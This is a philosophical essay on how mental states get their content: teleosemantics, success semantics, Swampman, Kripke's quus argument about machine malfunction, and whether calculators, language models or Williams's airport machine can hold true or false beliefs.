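Anscombe's shopper and detective use their lists for different purposes. Millikan thinks that the most primitive representations serve both purposes, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. A hen calls when she finds food, and her chicks come to eat. The call is descriptive because it works properly only if there is food, and it is directive because its function is to bring the chicks. The call presumably makes the chick run directly, without the chick forming a belief that there is food, consulting its desire to eat and drawing a conclusion. Millikan thinks the vervet calls are probably of this kind, and the frog's signal seems to be as well.

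Millikan considers pure description a more advanced achievement. Someone's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard doesn't commit her to any particular action. She may go to the cupboard if she wants to keep dry, or use the belief to infer whether Susan has returned the umbrella. But Millikan holds that representations of what is the case "have no ultimate utility" unless they combine with representations of goals. An animal must therefore be able to reason from facts and goals to actions before it has any use for a purely descriptive state. If she is right, describing and directing, which Anscombe illustrates with a detective's record and a shopper's list, were not yet separate in our early ancestors.

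This argument concerns what natural selection could have favoured, and it has less force for machines. An animal would gain nothing from storing facts it never used, but an engineer may have good reason to build a device that stores facts for other people. Even so, the device's records must meet Millikan's definition of a description, which says that a descriptive state has a truth condition that must hold if whatever uses the state is to perform its functions in the proper way. A defender of the pure recorder therefore has to say what uses its records and for what purpose.

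### Theories that look to the input

Karen Neander also appealed to functions but held that, in perception, content depends on the system that produces the signal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her theory, a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what the system is supposed to be responding to. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It is not sensitive to their food value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there, and a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived it.

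Neander's theory still allows for error. A frog with brain damage in the thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs, and its signal is then false. On this theory, the signal is about the moving thing rather than the light it reflects, because the frog's visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing. Neander thought that vision scientists need contents like these to explain how a brain uses an object's visible features to work out anything further.

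| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's signal means | Is it false when a pellet sets it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Whatever causes the signal | An insect or a pellet | No |
| Millikan | What must be so for the consumer to do its job in the usual way | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau | What ensures success in the job specific to the prey-catching system | A flying insect | Yes |
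| Neander | What the producer has the function of responding to | A small, dark, moving thing | No |

Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement with a fable about the kimu, simple creatures hunted in the valleys at dawn by predators called snorf. A mutation gives some kimu a liking for red and an inner state that red things cause. These kimu climb the hills to see the sunrise, so they escape the snorf and multiply. On Neander's theory the state means "red", while on Millikan's it means that there are no snorf nearby, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

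Papineau replies that the answer depends on what else the kimu do with the state. If it only ever gets them away from the snorf, "no snorf here" is a reasonable translation. If they can also use it to find apples or avoid blood, then all these uses succeed because the thing in front of them is red. This seems right, and it narrows the gap between the two theories, because the more uses a state has, the less its content depends on any one of them.

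Fred Dretske also began from the input. In his terminology, a state indicates something if, given normal background conditions, the state never occurs without it. Indication can't be false, so Dretske took a representation to be a state with the function of indicating something, a function it may fail to perform. His example was a marine bacterium containing tiny magnets that guide it down into the sediment on the sea floor, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby will lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it.

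Dretske pointed out that this apparent mistake in nature may not be one, because the magnets' only function may be to indicate the local magnetic field, which they have done perfectly. He proposed that a creature's states can be definitely about a distant thing, and not about the nearer signs of it, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. He later seems to have dropped this condition for content in general, but he still held that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

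Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. Some state of its brain already indicates the light. As the rat learns, this state comes to control its paw because it indicates the light. On Dretske's theory, the state now has the function of indicating the light and can serve as a belief. The belief's content comes from the input, but learning has made the state a belief by giving it control over movement. On this theory, an instrument whose states reliably indicated things but controlled nothing would have no beliefs.

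Neander appears to require less, since on her theory the effects of a perceptual state do not fix its content. But selection favoured the frog's visual system because it helped frogs catch food, so action is still part of the history that gives the system its function. If a surgeon cut the nerves to a frog's tongue, the frog's visual signals could still be false on both her theory and Millikan's, because a mechanism keeps its function even when it can no longer perform it. Both theories therefore fit the lenient position, on which past agency can be enough. A device with no such history would have to get its functions from somewhere else.

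### Success semantics

Truth can be defined without the history, by what a belief would lead its owner to do. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1927, in a passage that Nanay quotes in *Success semantics*. Ramsey imagined a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences. We can call this the belief that such caterpillars are poisonous, and it is true if they are, because then avoiding them is useful. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 under the name success semantics. On this theory, a belief is true if and only if, combined with any desire, it would cause actions that satisfy that desire. The belief's content is the condition that guarantees those actions succeed.

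Suppose Tom has a belief, and we don't know what it is about. When he wants to eat, it makes him go to the fridge. He will succeed if there is food in the fridge, but also if someone has left a sandwich on the floor in front of it. When he wants to prove to his flatmate that he has done the shopping, the same belief makes him open the fridge while she watches, and a sandwich on the floor would not help. As we consider more desires, fewer conditions would make all the resulting actions succeed. The one that remains is that there is food in the fridge, and this is what Tom believes.

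Tom's actions also depend on other beliefs, such as where the fridge is. To handle this, Papineau, who uses success semantics for creatures with beliefs and desires, first finds the condition under which a whole set of beliefs leads to success. He then compares sets that share a belief to work out what that belief contributes. Tom may also meet obstacles he has never thought about. The door handle may come off in his hand, even though he was right about the food. If his belief means whatever would guarantee success, it seems to mean that there is food in the fridge, the handle is sound, the floor will hold and gravity is as usual.

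In Simon Blackburn's version, the truth condition is what explains the success of actions based on the belief when they do succeed, so it need not guarantee success. Nanay keeps the link to success only for some very simple mental states, those that immediately precede and guide an action. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the problem of ignored obstacles defeats these revisions too. Blackburn's change seems to help with the door handle, since we would ordinarily explain Tom's lunch by the food and not by the handle. But this relies on our sense of what is worth mentioning in an explanation, which may already depend on what we take Tom to believe.

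Beliefs held with less than full confidence raise another difficulty. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida half believes something and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false. Her action therefore succeeds if what she half believes is false. Defenders answer that what matters is how she would act if she believed it fully, but this leaves open what a degree of belief is.

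Another objection, which Peter Godfrey-Smith pressed in 1996, is that the theory makes truth useless as an explanation. Papineau says that we ascribe content chiefly to explain success. A fisherman believes there are lobsters in a bay, sets his traps there and, if the belief is true, catches some. But if "true" just means "such as to lead to success", saying that he succeeded because his belief was true seems empty. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends such theories against this objection. In the fisherman's case, at least, the explanation is not empty, because it mentions the lobsters. It also implies that the same belief would have served him if he had wanted to photograph lobsters or keep his children away from their claws.

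### Beliefs that make no difference to action

Many beliefs seem to have nothing to do with success. A geologist may believe that it rained on a certain hill one morning ten million years ago and never act on that belief. To apply success semantics, we consider what she would do given any desire, so we might suppose she wants money and offer her a bet on the rain. But she would win the bet if the judges agreed with her, whether or not it had rained.

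If she wanted to stand on ground where rain fell that morning, her belief would send her up the hill, and her desire would be satisfied only if it had rained there. That gives the right condition, but the desire is itself about that distant morning. For Papineau, a desire's content is what the desire has the function of bringing about, and nothing she does can bring about rain in the remote past.

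Papineau could reply that thoughts are built out of concepts. His example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which probably nobody had before he wrote it down. It has a truth condition because its concepts belong to a system that produces useful thoughts. Similarly, the geologist uses her concepts of rain, hills and mornings when she packs a coat or plans a walk, and she can recombine them into a belief about ten million years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this sort of reply would have to be spelled out in detail to be fully convincing. If it works, it explains how an agent can have beliefs that make no difference to what she does. But it doesn't help a system whose states have never made any difference to action, because that system has no action-guiding concepts to recombine.

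A defender of the pure recorder might reply that even if a recorder has no desires, we could ask what its records would make it do if it had some. But the answer depends on how we connect the desires to the records. An engineer could connect them so that a record of rain made a machine that wanted to stay dry leave its umbrella at home. So hypothetical desires can show what a record means only if something in the recorder already settles how it should use the record.

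### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a creature that raises the opposite problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy with them. He can do everything Davidson can do, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on selection, none of his states has content, so he believes nothing, even when he steps around a puddle.

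Many people find this incredible, and it is especially hard to accept if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, then it presumably seems to him that something is red, which is already a state with content. Success semantics avoids this problem because Swampman has states that behave just like desires, and we can ask which conditions would satisfy them.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs and say that our intuitions about him are wrong. A good theory may overturn a few intuitions, as biology did when it stopped classifying whales as fish. Papineau now prefers to reply that teleosemantics is a discovery about what representation is in the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Every real creature that represents anything has a history of selection, and an imaginary creature without one is no more relevant than imaginary water with a different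 composition. He admits that teleosemantics would be false if Swampman existed.

Papineau compares representations to watches. Every actual watch has a designer, and to understand how it works we have to ask what the designer meant the parts to do, even if someone could insist that anything portable that shows the time is a watch, however it came about. The comparison shows why history is useful to an investigator, but not that history is what makes Swampman's sidestep depend on a belief about a puddle. An engineer who studied Swampman without knowing his origin would explain the sidestep exactly as she would explain Davidson's.

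Other philosophers also appeal to functions but don't define them by history. Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions by regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival. On these views, Swampman's eyes would have functions as soon as he came into existence, or at least once he had goals they contributed to. But these theories tie content even more closely to a creature that currently has something at stake, which makes it harder to attribute content to a machine that only records.

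### Whether the consumer has to move anything

In the examples so far, the consumers move tongues, legs and paws. Whether teleosemantics rules out a believer that never acts depends on whether a consumer could instead be another part of the same system that only processes what it receives.

If a consumer has to produce behaviour, a device that only records, such as a seismograph, has no content of its own. Its trace can still be false, because people use it. Engineers inspect bridges after a large reading, and the inspection is worthwhile only if there was an earthquake. Millikan's general theory covers maps and graphs as well as brain states, so it can treat the seismograph as the producer and the engineers as consumers. But the seismograph has its function because people designed it for their purposes, and Papineau regards representations of this sort as derived. Nicholas Shea, whose theory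 also explains content by what a system brings about, does allow functions that come from design. Even on his view, it is not obvious that the error belongs to the seismograph itself.

Papineau himself allows consumers that produce only further representations. In vision, one mechanism detects edges, and another uses its output to represent whole objects. The edge detector's states represent edges because the second mechanism treats them in ways appropriate to edges. Millikan similarly allows the belief about the umbrella to serve an inference about Susan, which, like the visual processing, involves no movement.

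But the representation of an object in turn gets its content from the mechanisms that use it. In an animal, this sequence of uses eventually reaches the muscles. In a pure recorder, it would end at a state that nothing used. On this account, that final state would have no content, so nothing would determine what counts as handling the earlier states appropriately.

The recorder might avoid this if its states were used to correct one another. Suppose an instrument predicts its next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and adjusts itself after each mismatch. The correcting mechanism uses the prediction, and it can succeed or fail without the instrument moving anything outside itself. If some process had kept the settings that predicted well and discarded the rest, as neural network training arguably does, the mechanism would also have the kind of history that teleosemantics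 requires.

A prediction in this instrument could be false, but perhaps only about the instrument's own readings. The frog's signal is about something in the world because frogs live on insects, not on images in their eyes. An instrument selected for matching one reading to another would do equally well whether earthquakes or passing lorries caused the readings. Dretske's proposal about learning suggests a remedy. If the instrument could detect the same earthquake through ground movement, sound and changes in well water levels, and could keep adding new methods, no fixed list of readings would describe what its states were tracking. Philosophers disagree about whether this solves the problem even for animals.

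A state that is about earthquakes may still not be a belief. Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics attributes representations to plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing. Patrick Butlin has proposed a stricter version for perception, in which the consumer of a representation must have separate processes for generating behaviour and for fitting it to circumstances. This would exclude the simplest organisms and anything that generated no behaviour. It is doubtful that even the frog has beliefs. According to Papineau, one channel of information guides its tongue, another steers it around obstacles and a third makes it jump away from looming shapes, and none of these systems can use the information the others receive. A belief about an insect would be available for more than one purpose. An instrument that used the same stored states in many different inferences would be more like a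 believer in this respect than the frog is.

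## A calculator that prints a wrong sum: whose mistake it is

A pocket calculator does little except work out results from what people type into it, and hardly anyone thinks it believes those results. Suppose a shopkeeper keys in 7 + 5, the calculator shows 13, and she charges her customer a pound too much. Perhaps the calculator merely malfunctioned and the only false belief was hers, though she may say afterwards that the calculator made a mistake.

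The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought that the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine outputs a false statement. Turing accepted that the abstract machines philosophers tend to discuss can never commit errors of functioning, because they are mathematical fictions with no parts that could fail. But he saw no reason why a machine should not commit errors of conclusion. It might type "0 = 1" over and over, or it might generalise from evidence, and any method of doing that will sometimes lead to false results.

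A wrong sum and a malfunction can each occur without the other. A joke shop could sell a calculator built to show 13 for 7 + 5, which would work as designed and still give a wrong sum. A calculator with two faults might show the correct sum, 12, because one fault cancelled the other.

Who made the mistake, if anyone did, also varies. A slip in the program is the programmer's mistake, but if a contact has corroded, perhaps nobody made one. According to one argument, software can never malfunction, which would make programmers responsible for more than the makers of other artefacts are. *Can't software malfunction* traces this argument to the assumption that programmers have complete control over what a machine does, and replies that software is now too complex for any technique to find every fault in it.

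Suppose Turing's generalising machine has records of ten thousand white swans and no others, and prints that all swans are white. Its parts work and its programmers chose a sensible method, but the conclusion is false. As in Frost's example of a false belief picked up through idle looking, there is a mistake although nobody did anything badly. The machine's conclusion is closer to a false belief than the shopkeeper's 13 is. But Turing adds that a machine can make an error of conclusion only if its output has a meaning, and he does not say where the meaning has to come from.

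### What counts as a malfunction

In base nine, 7 + 5 is 13, because the 1 stands for nine, not ten. So the shopkeeper's calculator would be right if it worked in base nine. If she keyed in 8 + 1 and it showed 9, she could rule this out, because base nine has no digit 9. But the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no amount of testing can settle every such question.

Kripke took the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later remarks on following a rule, which are mainly in the *Philosophical Investigations* and the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). In one remark, Wittgenstein observes that we talk as if a machine's future movements were already present in its design, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. Kripke described his version as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted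 in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), and did not claim to be giving Wittgenstein's exact view.

Kripke invented an operation called quus, which Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, uses to explain the argument about machines:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Suppose nobody has ever given a certain computer a number as high as 57. Everything it has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition. Someone now enters 68 + 57, and the computer shows 5. We would call this a malfunction. But if its makers had wanted it to compute quus, 5 would be the right answer and showing 125 would be the malfunction.

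A natural reply is that a machine is adding if it adds when it works properly. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs Kripke's response from the transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. In this reconstruction, Kripke uses multiplication as his example and rejects three suggestions in turn.

1. A machine multiplies if it gives the product of any two numbers. But no machine with a fixed amount of memory can do this. (Such a machine can add numbers of any length, because it only has to keep track of what to carry.)
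2. A machine multiplies if it carries out, however imperfectly, a program that would give every product if memory were unlimited. But every real machine sometimes fails and eventually breaks down, so what it does also fits other programs. It fits "nultiplication", for instance, which gives the product of any two numbers below some enormous limit and gives zero for the rest.
3. A machine multiplies if it would give the product whenever it didn't malfunction. But a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and whether it should multiply or nultiply is the very thing we were trying to find out.

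Kripke concludes that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program, so malfunctioning is not a physical property of the machine. The same event would be a success under a different program. We rarely notice this because calculators come from manufacturers who had a particular program in mind. If a calculator had fallen from the sky, there would be no manufacturer to ask which program it was meant to follow.

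Several people who commented on Feser's post objected that one could open the machine and look at the wiring. One, a former programmer, was sure that we could tell whether a calculator found on an alien planet was an adding machine. We can learn more from the wiring than from past results, since it lets us predict what the machine will do with numbers nobody has tried. But another commenter pointed out that what a circuit computes depends on which voltage stands for which digit. For example, a component whose output is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high computes "or" if high voltage stands for 1, but "and" if high voltage stands for 0. We also can't tell from the wiring alone that a melted part is damaged, because some parts, such as fuses, are designed to melt.

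Some philosophers resist Kripke's conclusion that a malfunction depends on what somebody intended. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual definition of computing a function, as applied to physical machines, already avoids the circularity. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, defends the view that artefacts are genuine objects and tries to account for malfunction on that basis. Even if Kripke is right, a malfunction may still be real, just as a debtor really owes money even though the debt depends on what people have agreed.

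The shopkeeper's calculator has gone wrong by its manufacturer's standard. But nobody manufactured the human brain, and Kripke thought that the same difficulty arises there. In teleosemantic theories, natural selection takes the manufacturer's place. Feser, following Jeff Buechner's account of Kripke, replies that for any program selection might have favoured, there is another with equal survival value. For example, quus with a large enough limit would have served our ancestors as well as addition did. The argument therefore gives no special reason to doubt that machines can be in error. If it succeeds, physical facts alone don't settle what counts as an error in anything, and a believer must get its standard of correctness from somewhere else.

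### True and false outputs without a believer

The calculator's display, like a till receipt, has derived intentionality because people use numerals to stand for numbers. According to two recent defences of language models, the models' sentences can also be meaningful, and so true or false, whether or not the models believe anything. One defence is based on the public language the words belong to, and the other on the designers' intentions.

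*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) begins with an ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls over a beach. The ant has not used the sentence. Grindrod asks whether a language model uses the sentences it produces, and first applies theories of how mental states get their content. He thinks that a model trained only to predict text does not meet the conditions these theories set, because its task relates words only to other words. If developers had trained it on an elaborate artificial language in which no word referred to anything, it would have learned to continue those texts just as well.

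Some philosophers think that further training changes this, because people then reward the model for true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage could make the difference, given that models produced impressive text without it. This is not a strong objection, because a small step can make that kind of difference. A clock doesn't tell the time until someone sets it, even though setting it takes a moment and making it takes months.

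Grindrod mainly argues that words need less in order to refer to something than thoughts do. The British philosopher Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into people who have dealings with its bearer, and can add to what the community knows about him, and people who only take up what others have passed on. Everyone alive today is in the second group for Aristotle, but can still refer to him. Grindrod thinks a language model is in the same position with every name. Evans also required speakers to intend to join in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops that condition.

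He finds further support in Millikan's account of language, which says that a word gets its meaning from what it has done for speakers and hearers that keeps it in use. On this account, an utterance can have meaning without a particular thought behind it. A word's past usefulness to people helps explain why a trained model produces it, but has nothing to do with the marks the ant leaves.

Grindrod claims that models themselves use words meaningfully, not just that readers can interpret the result, so he doesn't regard this meaning as merely derived. But he holds that it depends on a language that already existed, and he admits that words like "that" remain a problem, because their reference often seems to depend on what the speaker has in mind.

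*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's answers are true or false because its designers meant it to give true answers to questions. In one of the paper's examples, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, although no one at the bank was thinking of either. The general intentions of the bank and its programmers, together with the form each customer filled in, are enough to determine which one. Similarly, a thermostat that displays 70.3°F displays a truth if the room is at that temperature, because its designers built it to display the room's temperature. On this view, an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT, with no designers and no human writing behind it, would state no truths.

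The designer's purpose can't be the whole explanation, because the joke-shop calculator's makers wanted it to show 13 for 7 + 5, and the display is still false. It is false because of the public meaning of the numerals. Intentions matter more where public meaning leaves something open, such as which Samuel a message is for. The two accounts therefore seem to complement each other, and neither requires the machine to believe anything. If either is correct, a machine's false statements don't show that it has false beliefs, and its lack of beliefs doesn't show that its statements are meaningless.

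### The Chinese room and the robot

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in which he derided the idea of a thermostat with beliefs, is best known for a thought experiment about a system whose answers are right although nobody in it understands them. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and the rule book tells him which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are a story and questions about it. In the story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle sends out the characters for "no". His answers are as good as a native speaker's.

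Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols, not their meanings. The room also illustrates how an output can be false without a false belief. If a misprint in the rule book led Searle to send out "yes", the answer would be wrong, but Searle would not believe that the man had eaten the hamburger, since he does not know there is a hamburger in the story.

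Some critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, and that Searle is only one part of it. He answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Others make what Searle calls the robot reply, and say the room lacks a connection with the world. They suggest putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, which walks about, hammers nails and eats. Its symbol for hamburgers would then be connected with actual hamburgers.

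Searle responds that this reply already concedes that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He also argues that the additions make no difference. He asks us to imagine him inside the robot, still following his rule book. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the robot's limbs move, but he doesn't know this and understands no more Chinese than before. He concludes that the robot moves because of its wiring and its program, and has no beliefs or desires.

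If this is right, adding limbs to a calculator would not give it beliefs. Jerry Fodor objected, in a commentary published with Searle's paper, that Searle had merely described the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, one that runs through a man in the robot's head who doesn't understand the symbols. This seems fair, since a woman can understand Chinese even though none of her nerve cells does. Searle also overlooks a difference between the robot and the calculator. If the robot wrongly registers a hamburger on the table, it will close its hand on nothing. But it has failed by its own standards only if getting the hamburger was its own goal.

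### The argument from answerability

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that computers lacked the capacity to care, rather than sensors or limbs. In 1979 he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about what it takes to understand stories and conversation, but he later made a similar point about truth. A scientist who gets a result that her theory rules out has to check her instruments and repeat the experiment, and if the result persists, she has to revise the theory or give it up. In Haugeland's view, her claims are about the world, and the world can refute them, only because she holds herself to standards like these. A calculator that showed 12 for a sum one minute and 13 for the same sum the next would not check or correct either answer.

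Robert Brandom makes a related argument about a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't commit itself to anything by squawking the words. A person who says them also commits herself to other claims, such as that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green. Other people may ask for her reasons, and she ought to take the claim back if she can't defend it. Brandom points out that even a lump of iron responds differently to wet and dry surroundings, by rusting in the wet ones, so a reliable response can't be enough for a belief.

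Kripke finds in Wittgenstein an answer to the sceptic that also gives a role to other people. We say that a child means addition by "plus" once her answers generally agree with ours, and we correct her when they don't. The standard that her physical state could not supply comes from this practice of holding one another to account.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning" and contrasts it with "judgment", which is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He argues that a system capable of judgment would have to distinguish the world from its own representations of it, and care about the difference. Giannakidou and Mari's *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) connects Smith's view with Aristotle, who held that other animals can voice pleasure and pain but only humans have *logos*, the power of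 speech and reason. Because *logos* lets people tell right from wrong as well as true from false, Giannakidou and Mari treat the two kinds of judgment as belonging together. They conclude that a machine without *logos* can make neither, so ChatGPT cannot form even false beliefs.

They argue that judging something true takes both evidence about the world and a personal outlook of preferences, hopes and prior convictions, and that ChatGPT has neither. But they also say that this outlook plays no part in reporting that Ariadne has read *War and Peace*, as opposed to calling the novel a masterpiece. By their own account, a lack of preferences should not stop a machine from judging plain matters of fact. They could reply that even a plain report may depend on whom one trusts. The lack of contact with the world is a separate deficiency, which the robot reply is meant to remedy.

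These writers disagree about a good deal, but much of their reasoning fits into one argument.

1. A believer whose belief is false is itself in error. It is not enough that other people can count one of its states as wrong.
2. A thing is itself in error only if the standard it fails to meet is its own, and not just one that its makers or users apply to it.
3. A standard of truth is a thing's own only if the thing answers to it, by caring whether it has got things right and accepting correction when it hasn't.
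4. Only an agent can answer to a standard.
5. So only an agent can have false beliefs.
6. Anything that can have true beliefs can have false ones.
7. So only an agent can have true or false beliefs.

The first premise explains why the calculator's 13 is not a false belief, and Kripke gives some support to the second. The fourth is plausible, but the agency it involves may be slight. On Hieronymi's view, making up one's mind would be enough. Whether responsibility for one's beliefs also requires a will is a separate question.

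The third premise is the weakest. In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and barks up the oak. It seems to be wrong about where the cat is, though it isn't accountable to anyone. Similarly, a one-year-old who crawls to a box for her toy, after her father has taken it out without her noticing, is wrong about what is in the box. She gives no reasons and accepts no correction from anyone, though she can discover her mistake by looking inside.

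Brandom would say that dogs and babies respond to their surroundings with a kind of awareness but without concepts, so they have no beliefs in the full sense. This position is consistent, but like Davidson's claim that a believer must understand what a mistake is, it rules out the obvious explanation of why the dog is barking at the oak. A defender might add that a baby becomes answerable because adults treat her as answerable long before she is. Perhaps so, but she is already wrong about the box before she becomes answerable.

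The third premise may also confuse having beliefs with being good at forming them. A man who believes that the shop shuts at six and can't be bothered to check is careless, but he still has a false belief if it shuts at five. Judgment in Smith's sense is even more demanding, and people do without it for most of an ordinary day. The best reply is that the careless man is still subject to the standard, because he could check the closing time and we can fairly blame him for not doing so. But this reply replaces caring with the capacity to care about truth as such, which neither the dog nor the baby seems to have.

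The dog and the baby are agents, so they are counterexamples to the third premise but not to the conclusion. The dog's error seems to be its own because it wants the cat and is looking in the wrong place. Someone could therefore replace the premise with a weaker one, that a standard is a thing's own only if the thing has something to lose by failing to meet it. This would still exclude the calculator, which loses nothing by showing 13. But the weaker premise needs defending too, since people lose nothing by holding many of their false beliefs. A woman who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, just as Turing's machine might, and never lose anything by it. She has plenty at stake in other matters, and a defender of the weaker premise would have to explain why that allows her, but not the machine, to be wrong about swans.

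## A machine that can only print what it registers: belief and the will

Turing's machine prints that all swans are white as soon as its program reaches that conclusion, and it cannot withhold it. In "Deciding to Believe", first published in 1970 and reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a machine like this could know things but could not believe them, because belief requires a will.

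Williams began with five features of belief.

1. Beliefs aim at truth. By this he meant that we can call a belief true or false, as we can't with a habit, that to believe something is to believe that it is true, and that anyone who says "I believe it is raining" implies that it is. So it is paradoxical to say "I believe it is raining, but it isn't", although other people can say the same of the speaker without any paradox.
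2. The simplest way to express a belief is to assert what one believes. Someone who believes that it is raining says "It is raining." Adding "I believe" usually makes the assertion a little less confident.
3. People have many beliefs that they never express, and they can assert things they don't believe. A belief is therefore an inner state that a person's assertions may represent or misrepresent.
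4. Beliefs can rest on evidence. A historian may believe that people in ancient Crete spoke Greek because she believes certain reports of excavations. Williams took this "because" to be causal, so that if she stopped believing the reports she would, other things being equal, stop believing the conclusion.
5. Beliefs help to explain actions, in combination with what Williams called projects. A man who walks firmly onto a bridge probably believes that it is safe, but only if we can assume that he doesn't want to fall into the river.

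Williams then imagined a machine with some of these features. It gathers information about its surroundings through sensors, derives some of its inner states from others by something like inference, and prints sentences that express the results. It also distinguishes what it asserts from what it supposes for the sake of argument. This distinction is useful because what we suppose or imagine can also be true or false, as *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard course handout, points out.

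Suppose the machine is in an airport, registers that the incoming aircraft is late, and prints "The Lisbon flight leaves at nine". The sentence is true or false, and so, derivatively, is the state that produced it. Williams called such a state a B-state and denied that it was a belief, because the machine cannot assert anything other than what it registers. If it registers nine and prints "ten", it has malfunctioned; it is not trying to deceive anyone. It also cannot decide to say nothing. Williams thought that a believer must be able to decide whether to speak, and whether to say what he believes or something else.

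Yet Williams was willing to say that the machine knows when the flight leaves. Philosophers have usually taken knowledge to be true belief plus something more, such as good reasons. Williams thought they were misled by imagining an examiner, who already knows the answer and is testing whether someone else does. More often we don't know the answer and are looking for somebody who does. In another of his examples, a woman runs in to tell her secret lover, "He knows." It would be absurd for the lover to reply that the man had only heard it from gossip and lacked good reasons. The man knows because his true belief reached him through a chain of information starting somewhere near the facts. The machine's true states can arise in the same way, though it can also have false states and states that are true by luck.

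A printed timetable is also a reliable source, but nobody says that it knows anything. There is a better case for saying that the airport machine does, because it takes in new information and draws conclusions. Someone who thinks belief doesn't require agency would cite these abilities as reasons to say the machine has beliefs. Williams grants that the machine has these abilities, so he needs a strong reason to deny that it has beliefs.

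### Why the power to lie should matter

Insincerity is a feature of what people say, so it is not obvious why it should affect what they believe. Williams's reason seems to be that calling a state a belief distinguishes it from its expression. If a state did nothing except cause a certain print-out, we might as well call it an early stage of printing. When someone lies, however, their belief is clearly distinct from their assertion.

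However, the machine's states do more than cause print-outs. Its conclusion about the Lisbon flight depends on its record of the incoming aircraft, whether or not it prints that record. An engineer could confirm this by unplugging the printer and checking that the inferences continue. So the state is distinct from its expression, even though the machine has no will.

People who could not lie would also be a problem for Williams. Suppose a woman is born with a condition that makes her announce everything she believes. She cannot be insincere or discreet, but she surely believes that her flight leaves at nine, since she hurries to the gate at half past eight. A defender of Williams might reply that she still has a will in other matters and could decide to miss the flight. That is true, but then her ability to act on what she believes distinguishes her from the machine, and the explanation no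 longer depends on the ability to lie.

Williams said only that nobody had yet given the machine a way to be insincere. Suppose an engineer tries to do so by programming it to print a time one hour late whenever a passenger of a rival airline asks. The machine now prints sentences that don't match its states, even though it is working as programmed. But it still isn't lying, any more than the joke-shop calculator was, because it isn't trying to make anyone believe anything. To lie, it would need an aim, or project, such as making the rival's passengers miss their flights, and it would have to choose its words to serve it. Williams did not rest his case on the machine's lack of projects, but this seems a more important deficiency than its inability to be insincere, since deceiving people is only one of many things that someone with beliefs and projects can do.

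A dispute about people whose words and conduct conflict supports the same conclusion. A manager might sincerely say that her younger colleagues are as reliable as the older ones, but check only the younger ones' work. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, holds that such conflicts show that belief cannot by its nature be tied to both speech and action. Intellectualists tie it to speech and conscious judgement, and Williams's emphasis on assertion leans towards their view. If Marley-Payne is right to reject that view, the reason to doubt that the machine has beliefs is that it can do nothing with its information except print it.

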